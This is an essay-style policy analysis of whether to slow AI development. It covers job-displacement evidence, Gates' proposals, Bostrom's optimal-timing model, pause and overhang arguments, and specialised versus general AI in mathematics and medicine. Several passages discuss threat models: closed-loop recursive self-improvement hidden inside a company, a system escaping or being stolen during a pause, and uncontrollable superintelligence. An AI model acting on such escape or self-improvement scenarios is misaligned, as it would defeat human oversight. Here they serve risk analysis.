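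The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. In 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment for this group 19% below that of their peers. The original study compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the difference. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology might still explain some of it, if firms responded by cutting junior posts in the most exposed jobs first.

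Other data show much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official employment records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before, even though AI now writes most of their code.

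These findings may all be right. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, and an average across an occupation can hide a fall in junior hiring. If the change is in junior hiring, the headline unemployment rate could stay low for years while fewer people get the experience that senior jobs require. News Anyway's *Gates AI Jobs Warning Goes Beyond White-Collar Work* (2026) reports that Gates shares this worry and says it is hard to climb a ladder that has no bottom step.

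### Reserving work for people

Gates would support a worldwide agreement to slow AI development but isn't counting on one, according to RTVI's *Билл Гейтс*. He instead proposes that governments control how fast AI enters particular jobs. Some work would be "Human Reserved", so people would keep it even if a machine could do it. Gates compares this to a nature reserve, where a society could build roads but decides not to.

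Some of these jobs would be reserved for people permanently. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his essay, Gates says a robot shouldn't tell a patient that a disease is incurable, even though there is no technical reason it couldn't. Other jobs would be reserved temporarily to give workers time to adapt. He thinks it unrealistic to expect a 55-year-old who has spent his career in construction to take a job at an elder care facility and find the work fulfilling. Governments could therefore reserve some jobs now and phase AI in over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would remain in charge and use AI to do more.

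Gates also wants to tax robots and the tokens that AI models process. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and pays nothing comparable on a robot. Gates adds that companies can usually write off a robot as a business expense, but they can deduct wages too, so payroll tax is the clearer difference. He expects the new tax to slow the replacement of workers only "a little", while raising money for retraining and a safety net. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to tax tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.

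Gates leaves several hard questions open, including who would decide which jobs to reserve for people, how to stop companies from cheating and what would happen to trade if countries chose differently. The trade problem is probably worst for remote work. If one country reserved call-centre jobs, a company could route its calls to AI in another country. It couldn't do the same with bricklaying, so reservations should be easier to enforce for construction workers than for customer support staff, who Gates expects will be among the first affected by AI.

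Both policies slow the adoption of AI without slowing its development, so they could protect livelihoods but would not stop a criminal from using AI to attack a hospital.

### If adoption is already slow

Narayanan, who teaches at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor agree that people need time to adapt, but they think people already have it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because better models have to become useful products, and firms then have to adopt those products and reorganise.

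In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes how this happened in factories. A steam engine used to drive every machine in the building through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the equivalent reorganisation has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering.

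Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program from the company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in catching sepsis that the doctor hasn't yet noticed. They also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

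Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that drastic limits are unnecessary and would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they warn that governments would have to keep tightening such limits as AI became cheaper, until officials were deciding what researchers could publish. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In a set of slides, Narayanan summarises their advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion".

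The objection is strong for jobs. If an office takes ten years to reorganise around AI, its staff have much of that time to retrain, however fast the models improve. The objection is much weaker for crime, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise anything. For crime, they rely instead on defenders having the same tools. Programs that find flaws in software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

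But someone has to run those tools, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also accept that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. Their remaining disagreement with Toner is small, since all three oppose an indefinite ban and would use a short delay to prepare. Supporters of a general slowdown want a longer delay, and have to show that governments would use the extra time to prepare more.

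The slow response to social media poses some difficulty for advocates of a slowdown, and for Narayanan too. He told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to its effects. Governments had that decade without anyone slowing social media down, and they wasted much of it. If institutions often fail to use the time that slow adoption already gives them, a slowdown may not help unless it comes with money and deadlines. But it is also hard to be confident that "normal" policymaking will cope with a faster technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee.

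In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said the comparison with past technologies works unless there is some discontinuity, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research its AI was leading, but Narayanan doubted that the chart showed an imminent explosion. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the work between tasks that is hard to write down. He welcomes this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. But he wrote that the balance "can break" with full recursive self-improvement, and that regulating this closed loop is more important and practical than limiting compute.

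That qualification is substantial because it allows for a limit on one kind of AI development. It is still uncertain how close the loop is. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but cautions that METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. On the chart that Narayanan discussed, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero.

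Smith doubts that slowing down would help. If AI is going to start improving itself explosively in 2032, he argues, halving the pace of progress would only postpone this to 2037. Five years is a long time for most of the preparations in this section, and more than enough to pass a law, train a cohort of nurses or replace a power company's control systems. But these preparations would be of little use against a superintelligence that nobody could control. The case for adaptation is therefore strongest if AI continues to improve in steps that people can recognise and respond to.

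### What people learn from using AI

Some defenders of gradual release use society's need to adapt as an argument against Hassabis. Sam Altman, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), argued that people and institutions need to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks to adapt, and that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. If society adapts only to what it experiences, keeping general AI in the laboratory for another decade or two would have left people unprepared when it was released. Schools would have had no practice dealing with chatbot-written essays, and judges would never have seen a legal filing that cited invented cases.

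Good evidence supports Hassabis's own point that users find faults that in-house testing misses. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Epic's sepsis program failed only after it reached hospitals. Road safety also improved partly through experience. Bernardi and colleagues note that collisions with pedestrians in the United Kingdom rose, then fell as people became more careful and governments introduced speed limits and safety campaigns.

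This is a good reason to release systems in small steps, but not a reason to take those steps quickly. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months. If task length doubles every four months, each model can do tasks twice as long as the one before. If it doubles every seven months, each can do tasks about one and a half times as long. If the company released nothing for two years, the public would then face a 64-fold jump in task length at the faster rate and an 11-fold jump at the slower one. Frequent releases and slower development both make the steps smaller, and a government could encourage both.

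Learning from experience also requires early mistakes to be small. A rude chatbot does little harm, and everyone learns to watch for the next one. An engineered epidemic could kill a great many people before anyone learned from it, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to make one easier to engineer. For capabilities like that, developers can still release gradually, but give hospitals, vaccine researchers and security teams access months before everyone else.

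People also cannot adapt to models they have never heard of. AI companies use their newest systems for their own research before the public sees them. If AI began to build its successors in the closed loop that worries Narayanan, this would probably happen inside a company, and the public would learn of it only if the company or an outside inspector reported it.

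## The case against slowing down

Slowing down gives society more time to prepare, but it also delays any benefits more advanced AI could bring. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might prevent many of those deaths. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread concern about superintelligence, sets out this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He calculates how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, judging by their own prospects. Under many of his assumptions, they should wait a few years at most, even if launching it could well kill everyone.

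### Surgery and Russian roulette

Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, a game nobody needs to play. Bostrom instead compares it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live for several months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she will gain many healthy years. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying before then.

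The comparison fits individuals better than humanity. Everyone now alive will die, but humanity can continue without them. Bostrom therefore takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the *impersonal* view, which also counts people who might be born later, for future work.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he rounds the average remaining life to 40 years. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

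(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This figure is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67%.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires got it. Even if one person in a hundred got the full 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the average would be only 53.6 years and the threshold about 25%.

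### How long to wait

A patient who can wait for a better surgeon has more than two options, so Bostrom adds time to the model. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*, and safety research cuts it by a fraction *g* each year. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

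*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, they should launch at once. Under the formula, they should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is 18.6%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which cancels the gain.

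The table gives some of the waiting times.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

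(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. If research cuts the risk by 99% a year, a one-year wait is enough to remove nearly all of it. The longest waits are best at intermediate rates of progress. An early launch can therefore be the best choice either because the system is safe or because nobody expects to make it safe in time. With a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the best launch date is after 14 years, when the risk is still 69%.

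Bostrom tests whether other assumptions would change how long it is best to wait before launch. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, since centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the last, the wait rises to 8.4 years.

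That last adjustment could matter much more than it does here. Bostrom uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about consumption instead of years of life, and finds that a planner with a coefficient above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Above 1, the value of extra consumption has a ceiling, so no amount of it can make up for a substantial chance of extinction. Someone with a coefficient above 1 for years of life would turn down most of Bostrom's gambles.

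### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety researchers may learn much more once they can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore divides the time before wide deployment into the years before AGI exists and a deliberate pause after it is built. In his examples, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months of the pause and 25% a year for the next twelve. After that, the rate drops to 5% or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

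If AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause in Bostrom's model is 1.3 years. Five years of research before AGI arrives, cutting the risk by 5% a year, would lower it by only 23% in total, while the 1.3-year pause would cut it almost in half. Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how soon AGI arrives. In this example, the best choice is then to build AGI at once and still pause for 1.3 years. That raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, but fewer people die of other causes first.

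His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it. He also recommends basing the length of the pause on test results. In his testing model, launching sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing works better than fixing the date in advance.

The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Researchers would plausibly learn faster from a real AGI than from its predecessors, but the 70% and 25% figures are only illustrative. The model also places all the danger from AGI itself at launch. If a system could escape or be stolen during the pause, reaching AGI early would be riskier than the model implies. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once AGI is close, for example through new bioweapons, and this shortens his recommended pause.

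### What better medicine would change

This model partly supports Hassabis's wish to cure diseases with specialised tools first. The reason to hurry is that people are dying, so Bostrom finds that medical breakthroughs, especially against ageing, would make a longer delay optimal. He says AI short of AGI could produce such breakthroughs.

If medicine halved the death rate, people could expect to live another 80 years instead of 40. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, his basic formula would then give a wait of 6.6 years instead of eight months. With a 50% starting risk, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to 10%.

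The breakthrough could justify a delay before it reached patients. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. They would gain 50 years of safety research while facing the same risk of death that now comes with less than ten years of waiting.

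Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he never estimates how likely such systems are to produce a medical breakthrough, although one could change his conclusions considerably. He answered that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal timeline for superintelligence. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, this would be another reason to pause as late as possible. A government that accepted his argument would still have good reason to spend heavily on specialised medical AI, which could save lives and reduce the harm from waiting.

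### Whose lives, and whose decision

Even people who care only about their own survival would disagree about when to launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then by the formula someone with ten years left should wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Under many theories of fairness, their interests deserve extra weight, which would shorten the delay.

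The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the whole approach because most people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they will live. He doubts they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations literally, even though Bostrom states that the calculations do not support any particular policy.

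The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raised similar objections in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and so can whoever ends up deciding about AI. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison still leaves out Häggström's concern, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas nobody could opt out of a superintelligence.

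Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he had set aside. Another commenter asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most of them would surely call it a catastrophe, although on the paper's assumptions nothing of value would be lost.

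How much people care about distant generations is open to dispute. A commenter who sided with Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people who were asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. But the concern doesn't have to be strong to change the result. Another commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the chance of extinction at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. This is probably the most damaging reply to Bostrom, because it accepts all his other assumptions.

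Bostrom said in the same discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, perhaps one party in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories.

### Counting future people

Whether to slow down depends heavily on whether future people count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread through the nearby galaxies. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He concluded that safety still matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it.

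Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, since if the usable future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is ten million years.

Humanity shouldn't necessarily wait that long, because something else might destroy it first, and AI might stop getting safer. Suppose, for illustration, that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful superintelligence would remove this danger. If people care only about humanity's survival, they should wait until the risk at launch has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + *r*), where *r* is the yearly rate of safety progress. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, that takes 29 years. The same figures gave eight months when only the survival of existing people counted.

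The 2026 paper is consistent with the earlier one. The two reach different conclusions about the date because they consider different people. In 2003, Bostrom had already noted that someone concerned mainly with existing people would put more emphasis on speed, since those people have to live long enough to benefit.

### Growing out of danger

Even someone who gives future generations full weight might oppose slowing down if standing still is dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner make this argument about technology in general. They point out that stagnation is safe only if no risky technology exists yet. If one does, the danger continues for as long as society stagnates.

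Faster growth lowers this state risk by shortening the time society spends at each dangerous stage. It can also bring forward protective inventions such as better vaccines, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Some kinds of pollution have first got worse and then better as incomes rose, a pattern economists call a "Kuznets curve". Trammell and Aschenbrenner think existential risk could follow the same pattern, in which case faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

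They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A society growing more slowly than that can become both richer and safer by speeding up. However, several conditions have to hold.

Speeding up reduces total risk only if the danger comes mainly from time spent at each stage. If it comes from taking the next step, as in Bostrom's minefield, doubling the speed only brings the same danger sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), add that speed increases total risk if annual risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, if doing experiments twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because safety tests are rushed, finishing in half the time still doubles the total risk.

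Governments also have to use some of the new wealth to reduce the danger. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* makes an exception for "sufficiently extreme policy failures". A society that grew richer but kept spending too little on safety would get less of the benefit, or none.

A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that the argument would hold if the danger peaked high enough. Suppose society now faces a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction and would have to accept a 30% risk to reach safety. It could stay where it is for more than 3,500 years before its total risk reached 30%. Stagnation would still be fatal eventually, but society would have a long time to look for a safer route.

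The most important limit in applying the 2024 result to AI is that it concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which technology advances faster in every sector, while companies racing to AGI are speeding up one technology. Even general growth might favour the dangerous kind of AI. A question posted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AGI, and gains more from extra computing power.

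*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses Bostrom's older idea of *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Under this policy, a government could fund AI that designs vaccines while limiting the training of general agents. This would keep much of what Trammell and Aschenbrenner want from growth, but it would give up, or at least postpone, the help that a well-behaved superintelligence might provide against other dangerous technologies.

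*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a similar distinction for biology. It gives a 25% chance that experts are right about the coming dangers, a 50% chance that faster science could still bring those dangers forward, and a 50% chance that it could not also speed up the solution. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science does harm in this way, so the paper recommends treating faster science and lower technological risk as separate goals. These are one author's rough judgments about biology, and someone more worried about AI would use higher probabilities.

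### The overhang argument

Another objection is that a pause might only store up progress. If governments stopped companies from training larger models, factories could still make chips and researchers could still find more efficient methods. This would create an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power and ideas that companies could exploit as soon as the pause ended. Bostrom warns that the resulting burst of progress could be riskier than steady advance, and that people would have no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In a more extreme case, the pause might last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer, which would make such models almost impossible to control.

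Suppose that each year the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold and better methods double what each unit of compute can do. After a two-year pause, the first new run could be 64 times as powerful as the last one before it. Without the pause, companies would have reached the same level in several smaller steps.

But they would have got there just as soon. In this example, the pause doesn't make AI more capable on any date than it would otherwise have been. Its drawback is that it removes the intermediate models, from which developers and the public could have learned.

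The overhang might also be smaller than the example suggests. Companies buy many of their chips because they expect to train better models, and would probably buy fewer if they expected a long pause. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. Stopping progress is more realistic for chips, which come from a few factories, than for algorithms, which people can improve with pen and paper or on small computers.

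Governments could also end the pause gradually. A 64-fold increase is six doublings, so a regulator that doubled the permitted size of training runs every four months would spread the jump over two years. The overhang argument is therefore strong against a pause that covers only training and ends overnight, but much weaker against a steady limit on how fast capabilities can grow.

### How a pause can go wrong

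The overhang is one of 14 ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners warn of disaster and nothing happens, people may also stop listening to them.

Other objections concern poorly designed restrictions. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing for safety. Research might continue in secret or move to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could push research into military programmes, with more secrecy and a greater risk that a few people seize power. Under a treaty, some countries might be tempted to cheat and others might accuse them of it, and its enforcement could become oppressive.

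Campaigns to slow AI can also backfire. Governments that hear how powerful AI could become may race harder to build it, some activists may turn violent, and companies may unite against safety researchers. A pause could cause a recession that leaves people fighting over a fixed stock of wealth. It could also prolong dangers from existing AI that a better system might have countered.

A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water each time. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer.

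The commenter who expected a successful pause to stop chip progress also answered much of this list. He argued that several of the items describe a failed pause rather than a successful one. He added that countries already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that the world economy managed without AGI before. These are reasonable answers to the claims about tyranny and recession. They don't help much with cheating or military exemptions, because a government has to consider how a pause is likely to turn out. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research.

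The dangers also depend on who does the pausing.

| Kind of pause | How long it could last | Main dangers, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | Until a competitor catches up, which at present means months at most | Too little time, especially in a close race |
| One government imposes a moratorium | As long as the government keeps it | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, abuse of power |
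| Countries agree on a ban | Perhaps indefinitely | Secret programmes, oppressive enforcement, a ban that never ends |

Bostrom finds the company's pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests that pausing alone could be more dangerous than pausing together. In its main model, a leader that pauses alone can do so for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 29%. If everyone pauses together for 36 months and nobody cheats, the chance is 2.3%. It is a large assumption that nobody would cheat, and another that safety researchers would use the time well.

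Bostrom himself suggests a limited agreement if the United States and China are in a close race. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and use the time to work on the most urgent safety problems. Inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle.

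## What specialised and general systems have delivered

A pause on the largest training runs would barely affect most specialised tools, so the benefits it would forgo depend partly on how much those tools can achieve without general systems. Comparing the two kinds of system within one field is a fairer test of this than AlphaFold's success, because no chatbot was being used to predict protein shapes. General models now do best at most work that people do in words, while specialised models still lead in weather forecasting and in biology's main prediction problems.

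### Olympiad mathematics

In 2024 the best mathematical AI was specialised. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which handled only geometry, paired a small language model that suggested extra points and lines to draw with a program that worked out what followed from the diagram. Human proofs were too scarce to learn from, so DeepMind trained the model on 100 million computer-generated ones. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

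A second system, AlphaProof, covered other branches of mathematics. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, and learned by trial and error which attempts passed. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours in total.

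General models caught up within a year. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Google had given Deep Think a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, so this general system had some special preparation. Harmonic, a mathematics AI start-up, reported that its Lean-based system had solved as many problems.

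By 2026 the maths contest was too easy to separate specialised systems from general ones. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both claimed full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), and Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its answers. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks. The investor Deedy Das then tried the problems on four systems and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. Three were from makers of general models and one was from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up.

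### Research mathematics

Open research problems are a harder test, and the largest claims about solving them come from a general model. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether they can "blow up", that is, predict an infinite speed at some point. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6–10 million.

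OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came with a Lean version that passed the software's checks, so most mathematicians believe it. But they have found the 166-page paper almost impossible to learn from, and they dispute how much the proof settles. The official wording of the problem allows an external force to act on the fluid, and the proof uses a very contrived one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that the method can never work without such a force. Most specialists care about the case with no external force, which remains open.

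Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to a related result and had been using OpenAI's chatbot among other tools. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems, though OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)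 reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. Two of them depended on the third.

Three more claims followed on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics.

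| OpenAI's claim in 2026 | Checks so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | The Lean code runs, and experts broadly accept the result | The version without an external force; a clear written proof |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs exist for about 42% of the main results | Expert review of most of the rest |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI has published the model's output | Experts had only begun to study it in early November |
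| Yang–Mills | A committee of physicists has compared the Lean code with the written claims | Whether the result meets the terms of the prize problem |

Lean verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what the paper claims. A Cambridge team found that the Navier–Stokes code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

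This problem is more serious for the Yang–Mills claim. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that a proof of "weak existence" doesn't solve the official problem unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments of the more ambitious material are highly incomplete.

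There is less evidence that the manuscripts without Lean proofs are correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain possibly serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Caution is reasonable given OpenAI's record. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, when it had only found published solutions that the problem list's maintainer had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how the claim was withdrawn.

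Even allowing for many errors, the general model has moved far beyond olympiad problems. But this is weak evidence that mathematics needs a general system. OpenAI hasn't named the model or described its training, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was mathematical. AlphaProof also began with a language model, which suggests that a mathematics company could build on broad training and still sell a system that only proves theorems. Such a system might have reached many of the same results later, or at greater cost.

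General systems may have an advantage in choosing questions. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that AI could not yet do it. Some mathematicians now suspect that OpenAI's model devised some of its own problems, because the problems were so specialised or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

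### Medicine and finance

In medicine, a general model overtook a purpose-built one in 2023. That year Google gave its language model PaLM 2 extra medical training. The result, Med-PaLM 2, answered 86.5% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no extra training. For each test question, their software found similar practice questions and showed GPT-4 the worked answers it had already written for them. The software then asked the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.

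That comparison used two different base models, so it couldn't isolate the effect of medical training. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each medical language model with the general model it was built from, giving both three worked examples. On medical questions, the medical version did better in only 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

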